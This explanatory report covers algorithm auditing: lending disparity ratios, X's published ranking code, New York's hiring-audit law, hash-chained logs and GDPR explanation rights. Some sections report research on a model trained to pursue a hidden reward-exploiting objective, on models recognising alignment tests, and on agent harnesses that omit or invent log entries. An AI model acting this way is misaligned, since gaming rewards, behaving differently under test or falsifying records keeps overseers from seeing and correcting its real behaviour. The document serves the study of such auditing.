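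A regulator can often compel a company to hand over records and can act on what it finds, as New York's financial regulator could when it investigated complaints of sex discrimination by the Apple Card. But regulators tend to be short of specialists, and one with only a handful may end up reading other people's audits instead of doing its own.

### Forty approvals against fifty

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring in the United States. A group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The guidelines do not govern loans, but the same calculation can be applied to loan approval rates.

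In the months under audit, the lender approved 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.80, so the lender meets the standard exactly. If it had approved one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and it would have failed.

A result that turns on one application may owe a lot to chance. To estimate how much, the auditor can calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose ranges capture the true ratio about 95 times in 100. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio. For each group, the auditor divides the share refused by the number approved, then adds the two results:

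0.60/40 + 0.50/50 = 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025

The square root of this variance is the standard error, about 0.158. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.31. The interval runs from 0.80 × e^−0.31 to 0.80 × e^0.31, or from about 0.59 to 1.09. These 200 applications are consistent with a lender that approves women at three fifths of the men's rate, and with one that slightly favours women.

With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the standard error is a tenth as large and the interval shrinks to about 0.78 to 0.83. The larger audit rules out equal approval rates, which the smaller one could not, but it still doesn't show whether the lender's ratio is above or below 0.80.

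The standard therefore needs a rule for handling uncertainty. The lender passes both audits if the regulator looks only at the measured ratio, but fails both if the lender must show that the whole interval lies above 0.80. Either rule is defensible, but someone who reads only "passed" or "failed" would not learn that the result depended on which rule was chosen.

A government can also change what follows from the figure. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. The Justice Department said that guidelines of this kind had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because they could make employers liable for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission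 (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action on the interpretive parts for November 2026, and that the EEOC expects no effect on how other agencies apply the guidelines. The opinion doesn't bind the courts. If the guidelines are rescinded, the EEOC would no longer treat an employer's ratio of 0.70 as a warning sign, even though the ratio itself would not have changed.

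### What the ratio leaves out

If the lender replaced its model with a lottery that approved 40 women and 50 men at random, the ratio would still be 0.80. Selection rates don't show which women or men were approved, so the lender could refuse every solvent woman and approve the insolvent ones without changing the result. The applicant with the wrong arrears in her file is one of the 60 women refused, and the ratio doesn't distinguish her case from the other 59.

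The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. If the women who applied had more debt than the men, a lender that treated identical applications identically would still approve fewer women. If the women had less debt, equal approval rates could hide discrimination against them. The figures also leave out women who never applied because they had heard that the lender was hostile.

Paired applications that differ only in the applicant's sex are better evidence of how the model uses that information. A model that ignores sex would pass such a test, but it could still fail the four-fifths test if it penalised part-time work, which is more common among women in many countries. To judge that penalty, an auditor has to find out whether part-time work predicts missed repayments, and whether another measure would predict them equally well with less effect on women. The Uniform Guidelines have a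 similar second stage for hiring, in which an employer can show that a procedure with an adverse impact is related to the job.

### What each kind of access allows

Each of these tests needs a different kind of access. Researchers often distinguish between "black-box" access to outputs alone, "white-box" access to the code and internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to the surrounding documents and deployment details.

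| Access | What an auditor of the lender could do | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit paired applications; compare approval rates | The cause of a difference; behaviour that no test application happened to trigger |
| Code and model internals | See where postcode enters the score; change it and rerun the model | Whether the lender used this version, with these settings, on real applicants |
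| Documents, records and staff | Learn who chose the pass mark and why; check how often officers overrode it | Whatever nobody wrote down or will admit |

Testing outputs can be enough to establish a harm. Bekavac and Mayer cite Twitter's own study, which found that the company's ranking algorithm boosted mainstream right-wing politics more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. Readers can accept this result without seeing the source code. But correcting the imbalance requires knowing whether it came from the choice of candidate posts, the weights that rank them or something else, which outputs alone rarely show.

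### Reading X's published code

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines. Its owner, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that this would let any interested person determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer examined the version that X released in September 2025. Such audits are rare. An earlier review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies found only one that inspected source code directly.

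The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer used what they call a backwards walk. They listed the components that X had described as live or recently changed, went to the code that assembles the finished timeline, and traced each decision back to the data or software that produced it. They also checked that the main timeline program in the release could reach each component. This check was necessary because X had left old code in place. Files from 2023 that the 2025 timeline no longer uses contain 36 references to missing parameters, which an auditor could easily have reported as gaps in the current system.

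They then sorted the remaining components by how much an outsider could inspect.

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | A call to an outside service, and the kind of answer it returns | The labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts |
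| IV: opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into timelines |

A single post shows how the classes combine. When the system considers showing a reply to someone who doesn't follow its author, an external model predicts how likely that person is to like it, repost it and so on. The code multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score. Both factors are defaults that X can override. The 30 weights are also in the code, but they all default to zero, so the published version would give every post a score of zero if run unchanged.

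Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends of this kind, where code in the current timeline depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. One concerns the blue checkmark that X sells. In 2023 the code multiplied paying authors' scores by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code passes the author's status to the ranking model instead, and an outsider can't tell whether the checkmark raises the score, lowers it or makes no difference.

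Some omissions are easy to defend, since spammers could use published spam rules to avoid detection. But outsiders can't check whether that defence fits a particular omission. Even publishing the prompts and weights would not be enough to explain a past decision. Grok labels a post once and the system stores the label. An auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label, so they would need the stored one.

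The audit also cannot show what X runs in practice. It covers one release, and Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the separate, rewritten repository that X published in January 2026. Readers cannot confirm that published code is the code in use, a problem that cryptographic audits try to solve. The audit therefore established rather little as a check on X. It is more useful as a list of specific information to request, because the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a route to non-public data from large platforms, and a request for "the production values of the 30 ranking weights" is much harder to deflect than a request for transparency.

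### Searching a model for a planted objective

Nobody has a complete list of the problems in X's code or the lender's approval rates, so nobody can say what the auditors missed. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, describes an experiment in which auditors looked for a problem that had been planted. Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models are programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and they make mistakes. The training material described several invented mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting some of them. The model then also exploited others that they had never rewarded.

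Four teams who knew nothing of this training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

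This is suggestive evidence for giving auditors more access, but it comes from one model, and only one team lacked that access. That team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams also had training data that spelled out the reward models' supposed mistakes, and a real provider's data might contain nothing as helpful.

In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same search to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the results of many parallel investigations raised the figure to 42%. *AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours that direct questions don't reveal, let researchers compare auditing tools. Tools that examined the models' internals helped in some cases, but the auditing agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and used only the models' outputs. Access to a model's internals apparently helps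 only to the extent that the auditor can use it. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour.

These exercises quantify how much a clean result is worth, which most audits leave vague. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an auditor uses a method that would find it 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6%. With a 13% success rate, it falls to about 9%. The auditor can truthfully report "no evidence of a hidden objective" in either case, and readers will probably take more comfort from that than they should.

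### When a model suspects a test

Recent language models often recognise that they may be in a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic had found in November that the model raised this possibility more often than its other recent models did, and said that this made real-world behaviour harder to predict.

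A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it does in ordinary use. It may, for example, refuse to help with fraud just as firmly in both. But a test that the model recognises is direct evidence only about how it behaves in recognised tests, and the auditor wants to draw conclusions about ordinary use. Repeating the test a thousand times reduces the statistical error but does not solve this problem.

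The lender's scorecard does not have this problem, since it adds up points the same way for everyone. But if the lender used a language model to read application files, a batch of files that differ only in the applicant's sex might be easy to recognise as an audit. The regulator could replay real applications, or compare the test results with decisions the lender made when it was not being examined. Both require records of real decisions, so the regulator would depend on what the lender had kept.

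### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates or choose people for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity and compares them, much as in the lender's test. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish results that show a large disparity and keep using the tool.

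*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the world's first law to require the publication of bias audits for commercial algorithms. It prefers the term "disparate impact audit" because the audits cover only one kind of bias and a narrow set of groups. Its investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports covering 116 audits as of early November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

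An employer that posts no audit may still be complying with the law. It might not use an automated hiring tool, or it might have decided that its tool does not "substantially assist or replace" human discretion and so falls outside the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the law essentially leaves that decision to employers. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from defiance of the law. The researchers whose work Consumer Reports describes also suspected that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding the rest, because a published audit that shows bias could help someone sue. If they are right, the published audits are more favourable than audits overall, and it would be a mistake to judge hiring tools in general by them.

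The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to file complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 when they reviewed the same 32.

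These were potential violations, which nobody has adjudicated. They involved issues such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for a consultancy that sells such audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But most complaints fail to reach the department, so it is poorly placed to say that violations are rare. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

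Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes an agency with a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner with a background in federal consumer protection. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. The alert also advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, which suggests that some haven't yet done so.

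### Organisations that prepare for their auditors

In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power wrote about the spread of auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". Auditors can't check everything an organisation does, so they look at its procedures and records. The organisation responds by producing procedures and records that an auditor can check. Its real work may carry on much as before, or may shift towards whatever the auditor measures. In either case, the audit can meet its own standards and reassure everyone without having examined what people were worried about.

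The lender could do this easily. If it approved 39 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, its ratio would be 39/50, or 0.78. It could then refuse two more men, which would raise the ratio to 39/48, or 0.81, and pass the audit without approving any more women.

For *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) spent twelve months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an external AI audit. AstraZeneca also funded the research. He concludes that audits of this kind have serious conceptual, technical and institutional limits, but that well-designed ones help organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks. He thinks an auditor's operational independence contributes to an objective evaluation. He also warns that without established good practice, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify and may do more harm than good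 by giving "a false sense of security".

The two positions are compatible up to a point. Making an organisation auditable can improve it. A lender that starts to record overrides and keep old versions of its model because an auditor will want them becomes easier to hold to account, even if the first audit is a formality. Regulators can also make it harder to pass an audit just for show by collecting their own evidence, testing without notice and checking the number of approvals as well as the ratios. Checking approvals would reveal a lender that had improved its ratio only by refusing two more men.

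Better standards and more independent auditors would help less with what went wrong in New York. Employers there could decide for themselves whether they needed an audit, and the agency that was supposed to read the published audits missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff later found.

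## What can logs prove, and what can they not?

A log can show that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it. By itself, it cannot show that the entry was true, that the system recorded everything that happened, or that the decision was sensible. These gaps also limit any audit that relies on the log.

### What a useful record holds

To reconstruct the applicant's refusal, an investigator needs much more than her name and her score.

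| Item | In the lender's case | What the investigator could not settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Her income, arrears and years at her address, as the model received them | Whether the model scored her data or another woman's |
| Model version | Scorecard 3.2 | Whether the model that refused her is the one the regulator audited |
| Instructions | For a language model, the prompt in force that day | Whether someone had told the model to distrust certain postcodes |
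| Configuration | A pass mark of 50 | Why 10 points led to a refusal |
| Output | 10 points, refuse | Whether the letter matched the result |
| Human action | The officer opened the file and let the result stand | Whether anybody reviewed the refusal |
| Approval | The manager who authorised this version and pass mark | Who answers for the rule |
| Time | When each event happened | Whether the review came before the letter |

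These items are usually stored in different places. One program logs the score, another applies the pass mark, and the manager's approval may exist only in an email. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) compares more than 25 existing formats and finds none that covers all the layers involved. The paper proposes a single record for each decision that brings these items together.

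*Accountability Capture* distinguishes between records *from* a system, which describe what it did, and records *about* a system, which describe how people commissioned, built, tested and deployed it. Neither kind can replace the other. A test report on scorecard 3.2 doesn't show whether the lender was using that version on the Tuesday in question. A log can show that, but not why anyone thought the version was fit for use.

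Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, design a log that gives every model, dataset and deployment a fixed identifier. It also records a manager's approval or waiver as an event like any other, with the manager's reasons and conditions attached. In one of their invented scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. The log would show which version was live, which prompt it was using and who had approved its release, but the bank would still have to interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice.

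### A chain of three entries

Many proposals for trustworthy logs rely on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

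A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint. The chain starts from an arbitrary number, here 17.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 3 × 17 + 70 = 121 | 21 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 × 21 + 50 = 113 | 13 |
| 3 (the applicant) | 10 | 3 × 13 + 10 = 49 | 49 |

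The person in entry 2 scored 50, which is enough for a loan, but the lender refused him by mistake. When he complains, an employee changes his score in the log to 40. Anyone who recalculates the chain now gets 3 × 21 + 40 = 103, which gives a fingerprint of 03 instead of 13. If the employee also changes the 13 to 03, the fingerprint for entry 3 is wrong, because 3 × 3 + 10 is 19 and the log has 49.

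The employee can also replace the 49 with 19, and then the whole chain is consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of the original 49 out of the employee's reach can expose the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising and logging the actions of AI software, acknowledges this: an insider who rewrites the entire log escapes detection unless an outside copy of the latest fingerprint exists. A lender could send that fingerprint to its regulator every evening. (The toy function has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a cheat could easily find another score that fits. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which no published method makes this practical.)

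An outside copy also protects the end of the log. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain, but deleting entry 3, the last one, leaves a shorter chain that passes every check. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recalculate a log's chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it. This works for a cut in the middle, but it reveals a cut at the end only if someone has kept a fingerprint from the deleted part.

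Suppose that, between entries 2 and 3, the credit officer approved a loan for a friend who had 10 points, and the software cannot record such waivers. The fingerprints are still 21, 13 and 49, so the chain verifies and the regulator's copy matches. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the software numbers only the entries it writes, so no number is missing. The log has integrity but is incomplete, and no calculation on its entries can reveal the omission.

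*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists completeness as a "non-goal". In tests on simulated activity, the recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms, but all of those attacks were on entries it had already written.

### When the party under scrutiny writes the log

A hash chain also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on AI agents, which are language models that can act through other software, for example by editing files or sending emails. The harness, the program that runs an agent and carries out its requests, also writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its own log as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain passed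 verification in all 28.

Logs can also lose events without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one request at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs with one model, rejections went unrecorded for this reason or one other. Among 365 unaltered logs from several harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The fault may therefore be rare in other harnesses, but a reader can't tell from a log whether it is one of the misleading ones.

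Careful reading was a poor safeguard against tampering. The researchers made one change to each of 115 logs and asked readers to identify the altered logs. One of the better language models flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Comparing the harness's log with a second log worked much better. The researchers kept their own log, outside the harness, of what passed between it and the model, and compared the two to find events that the harness had omitted or invented. This method found 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and 109 of 115 in another. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

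The lender is in a similar position, as is a carmaker such as Tesla that holds the data its cars record in a crash. But other organisations may have records the lender did not write. A credit bureau, for instance, logs each request for an applicant's history. If the bureau logged 212 requests from the lender on that Tuesday and the lender's log has only 209 scores, the investigator can ask about the other three.

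### One missing field

Suppose the lender requires an officer to approve every refusal before the letter goes out. If the log has no field for that approval, it cannot show whether the lender followed this rule, however many entries it has.

Nian and colleagues state this as Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents*. Let π be a rule that a computer could check, and let F_π be the set of fields needed to check it. If at least one of those fields is missing from the records of every step that could help decide the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, meaning that the rule is undecidable from the whole record L.

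The proof takes a few lines. To decide the rule, a checker must find every field in F_π in the relevant steps. If a field is missing from every one of those steps, combining them does not supply it, so the checker cannot return "comply" or "violate". The researchers admit that this is not a deep result. It matters because whoever designs the log's format, perhaps an engineer trying to save space, decides which rules anyone can check later.

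The proposition holds only if every field in F_π is necessary. Suppose the rule required both an approval and a senior officer's signature, and a reliable log showed that nobody had approved a refusal. That log would be enough to prove that the lender broke the rule, even without a field for signatures.

The lender can't repair such a gap afterwards. Investigators can sometimes infer what happened from other evidence, but they can't recover a detail that left no trace. Signing an old log proves only that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

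### Replaying a decision

Even a complete log may not show whether a decision was right. The investigator loads scorecard 3.2, enters the data recorded for the applicant and gets 10 points again. This shows that the lender applied its model consistently. But the arrears in the data still belong to another woman, so the replay repeats the mistake.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection. A model scores a payment at 0.72, just below the 0.75 at which the rules require a review, so the payment goes through and later proves to be fraudulent. A replay would produce the same score and let the payment through again. To judge the decision, an investigator has to determine whether the model should have scored the payment higher and whether 0.75 was a suitable threshold for that type of payment. Some of the evidence is in records about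 the system, such as the reasons given for choosing 0.75.

Logs of human review have the same weakness. An entry may show that the credit officer opened the applicant's file and confirmed the refusal four seconds later. The review looks like a formality, though she could have read the file on paper beforehand. Solozobov accepts that the proposed framework cannot use the record alone to distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one.

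### One claim about emails, tested five ways

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) presents a hypothetical teaching case in which several of these problems arise together. A firm uses an AI agent to summarise documents and email them, and states that "a person approves every external email".

Nobody can check that statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify a rule, period or set of records. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment in advance. The new claim is easier to check but weaker. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it can be true even if a person approved a batch at once.

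The evidence comes from three logs. The agent writes one. An authorisation server, which issues the approvals, writes another, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through writes the last. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Supported**, if the evidence shows that the records captured every email covered by the claim and that each one complied.
- **Contradicted**, if the records prove that even one email broke the policy.
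- **Undecidable** in every other case, and the auditor must then name the missing record.

Zhao applies these verdicts to five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
| B | All three logs agree about one email, and a person approved it before the gateway delivered it | This email complied, but the claim needs the same for every other email |
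| C | An email went to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window; the server's log is complete for the period and has no approval | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry for an email names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and valid, and lists three emails; the gateway lists four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

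In state C, the confirmation does not satisfy P-7, because the agent's own interface wrote it and P-7 requires an approval from the server. This holds even though someone may well have meant to send the email. In state D, the log that the firm lost might have contained the missing approval, so the auditor would not be justified in finding that the agent broke the policy. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

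Zhao derives three conditions for a verdict of "supported". The first is coverage, which requires evidence, such as a log the agent does not write, that rules out an unrecorded violation. The second is authorisation, which requires independent records showing that a person approved each action with its particular details, here the recipient and attachment. The third is completeness beyond integrity, because signatures and hash chains on the agent's own log do not prove that nothing is missing from it.

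The proofs all compare two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log can't tell these histories apart. If the claim is that the agent sent only approved emails, a verdict of either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them. Contradicting a claim like this is much easier than supporting it, because one well-documented exception is enough.

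The proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them, and that the other logs are accurate. Dai and colleagues' experiment shows that a harness can log things that never happened, so an auditor can't take the first assumption for granted. All three logs in the case belong to the same firm and are independent only in that different teams run them, so a court might reasonably want a record from outside the firm. Zhao has not yet tested the method on a real system.

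### What platforms record by default

An auditor may not be able to establish which system made a decision. A label such as "credit assistant, version 12" identifies the system only if nobody can change what the label refers to. A single fingerprint calculated from the model version, instructions, tools and settings is safer, because a change to any of them would change the fingerprint.

Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, looked for such fingerprints in the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for releasing software and 27 for running AI models and agents. In August 2026, none of the 47 recorded one for the full running configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms kept numbered versions that customers are not supposed to be able to alter, but these may not fix everything that runs. Saved versions on Google's Vertex AI refer to some files by address, and the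 contents of those files could change. On Vercel, a customer's routing rules can switch the model that answers without creating a new version.

The survey graded every platform twice, the second time without access to the first grades, and neither pass found a platform that recorded the fingerprint by default. But the survey covered documentation, and a platform may record more than its documentation describes. Customers can also build their own fingerprints. The result shows only that a lender that accepts the default settings probably won't have the fingerprint.

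Thirteen of the 20 software-release platforms recorded by default who had approved a release and when, compared with eight of the 27 AI platforms. Azarang began the work after finding a release process that had approved an AI system based on 14 evidence records. The field identifying the system that the evidence described was empty in all 14.

### How people respond to being recorded

*Accountability Capture* surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, in 21 countries, about record-keeping in their organisations. Eighty-seven said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47 said it also kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was for the better. Some said colleagues had become more careful about customers' details or more serious about documentation.

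However, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One reported colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and then reversing them after the audit. If the lender's staff did this to entries in a hash chain, anyone with an outside copy of the fingerprints could detect it. But a chain would not expose an officer who enters a case late, describes it too kindly or never enters it, which the paper lists among the ways people can undermine record-keeping while appearing to comply.

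The researchers recruited these people through an online panel. Most had five years' experience or less, and they often described what others had done. A single account of altered records shows that alteration can happen, but not that it is common. Record-keeping might also change the decisions. If managers at the lender start counting overrides, the credit officer may stop overriding refusals even when she should.

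### When several firms supply one decision

The lender uses the software company's model and credit histories from a bureau, and may run everything on a cloud company's servers. The applicant complains to the lender. But as Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs.

A lender that uses an outside AI service often logs only what it sent and what came back. The log leaves out the model version, the prompt, any documents the service retrieved and the thresholds it applied. The provider may also update or replace its model. If an applicant who was refused in spring complains in autumn, the lender may be unable to find out which version scored her, let alone run that version again.

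Ojewale and colleagues suggest that firms exchange signed pointers. The provider would give the lender a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the model version and a fingerprint of the model file, and keep everything else confidential. In a dispute, the provider would have to produce the matching entry. This seems a reasonable compromise, but a pointer doesn't stop the provider from deleting the entry or refusing to show it.

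Bindschaedler and colleagues face the same difficulty in disputes between two organisations that don't trust each other's logs. They publish fingerprints on a public blockchain, so neither side has to accept the other's copy or agree on a third party to hold one. The two sides must still agree in advance who will store the underlying records and who may read them. The lender is best placed to negotiate this before it signs the contract, when it can still choose another provider.

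Records are hard to reconnect to a decision once they have been separated from it. Nian and colleagues note that people often copy an agent's output into emails and reports that drop the information about its source. They tested hidden statistical marks in generated text that identify which of several agents wrote each part. With all other identifying labels removed, between 21% and 25% of the method's attributions were correct, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. Even much more accurate attribution would not show whether anyone had followed a policy.

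### What logging costs

The cryptography takes little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about 51 gigabytes for 100 million events. The contents of the log can take far more space. *Accountability Capture* cites mobile apps that produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes.

Solozobov proposes limiting the volume by keeping a brief record of every decision, a more detailed one for some, and a full one for those with high stakes. But the lender has to decide what to keep before it knows which decisions people will contest. Refusing a small loan may look unimportant until it turns out that the same data error has affected hundreds of applicants.

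Logs of an automated system also record the activity of the people who work with it. In the practitioner survey, 47 of the 100 respondents said their organisations used such records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". Ojewale and colleagues argue that logs should not become an excuse for watching workers, and that organisations should record who reads the logs.

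A full record also affects the applicant's privacy, because it contains her income, debts and address. Data protection rules generally require the lender to keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. But deleting data can destroy evidence. *Accountability Capture* mentions a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it had not matched. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

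The design in *aiAuthZ* partly solves this problem. It encrypts the personal details and builds the hash chain from their fingerprints, so the lender can later erase the details without breaking the chain. The log would still prove that the lender refused someone on that Tuesday, but nobody could check what data the model had used. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. If the lender erased the details after six months, nobody investigating a complaint in the seventh month could tell whose arrears the model had counted.

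## What do the law and the courts ask for?

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs mainly helps regulators. Other rules entitle a person to reasons for a refusal, let a court review a public body's decision on the reasons it gave, require an organisation to check its system for bias, or control which machine output a court may accept as evidence. Several of these rules can apply to one refused loan. They differ in who receives the information, when it must exist and what it must contain, so a lender can comply with one and still break another.

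### Reasons for the person refused

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. The leading judgment on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The Vienna court hearing the case noticed that the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly be the assessment that led to the refusal.

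The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must, by law, be faithful to the process the company used. If the company had used one calculation for the operator and described another to CK, it had to explain the one that produced the refusal.

The explanation must also be usable. The GDPR lets people contest such decisions, and the Court reasoned that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons. Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed account of every step is therefore not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible to the person who receives it. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

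The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the company has some freedom to choose which change to mention. But the same article of the GDPR also gives people access to their data so that they can check it. The applicant could therefore discover another woman's arrears in her file even if the lender's letter mentioned only her income.

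It is less clear how to check that an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value she scored on each factor and the ranges that earned each value. To let her verify this information, the expert wanted the company to add a year of other people's scores produced by the same rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out Austria's general denial of access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, by contrast, had let a judge consider a secret risk score at sentencing in the *Loomis* case.

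This compromise leaves the checking to a forum that can see everything, which seems sensible if the forum has the expertise to use it. It may be slow. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the Court of Justice gave its answer more than five years after that ruling.

The GDPR right applies only if the decision is solely automated, and the lender has a credit officer who can override the model. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the firm receiving the score draws strongly on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a lender whose officer routinely lets the score stand. If so, a log showing that the officer had the file open for four seconds could help the applicant establish that the right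 applies.

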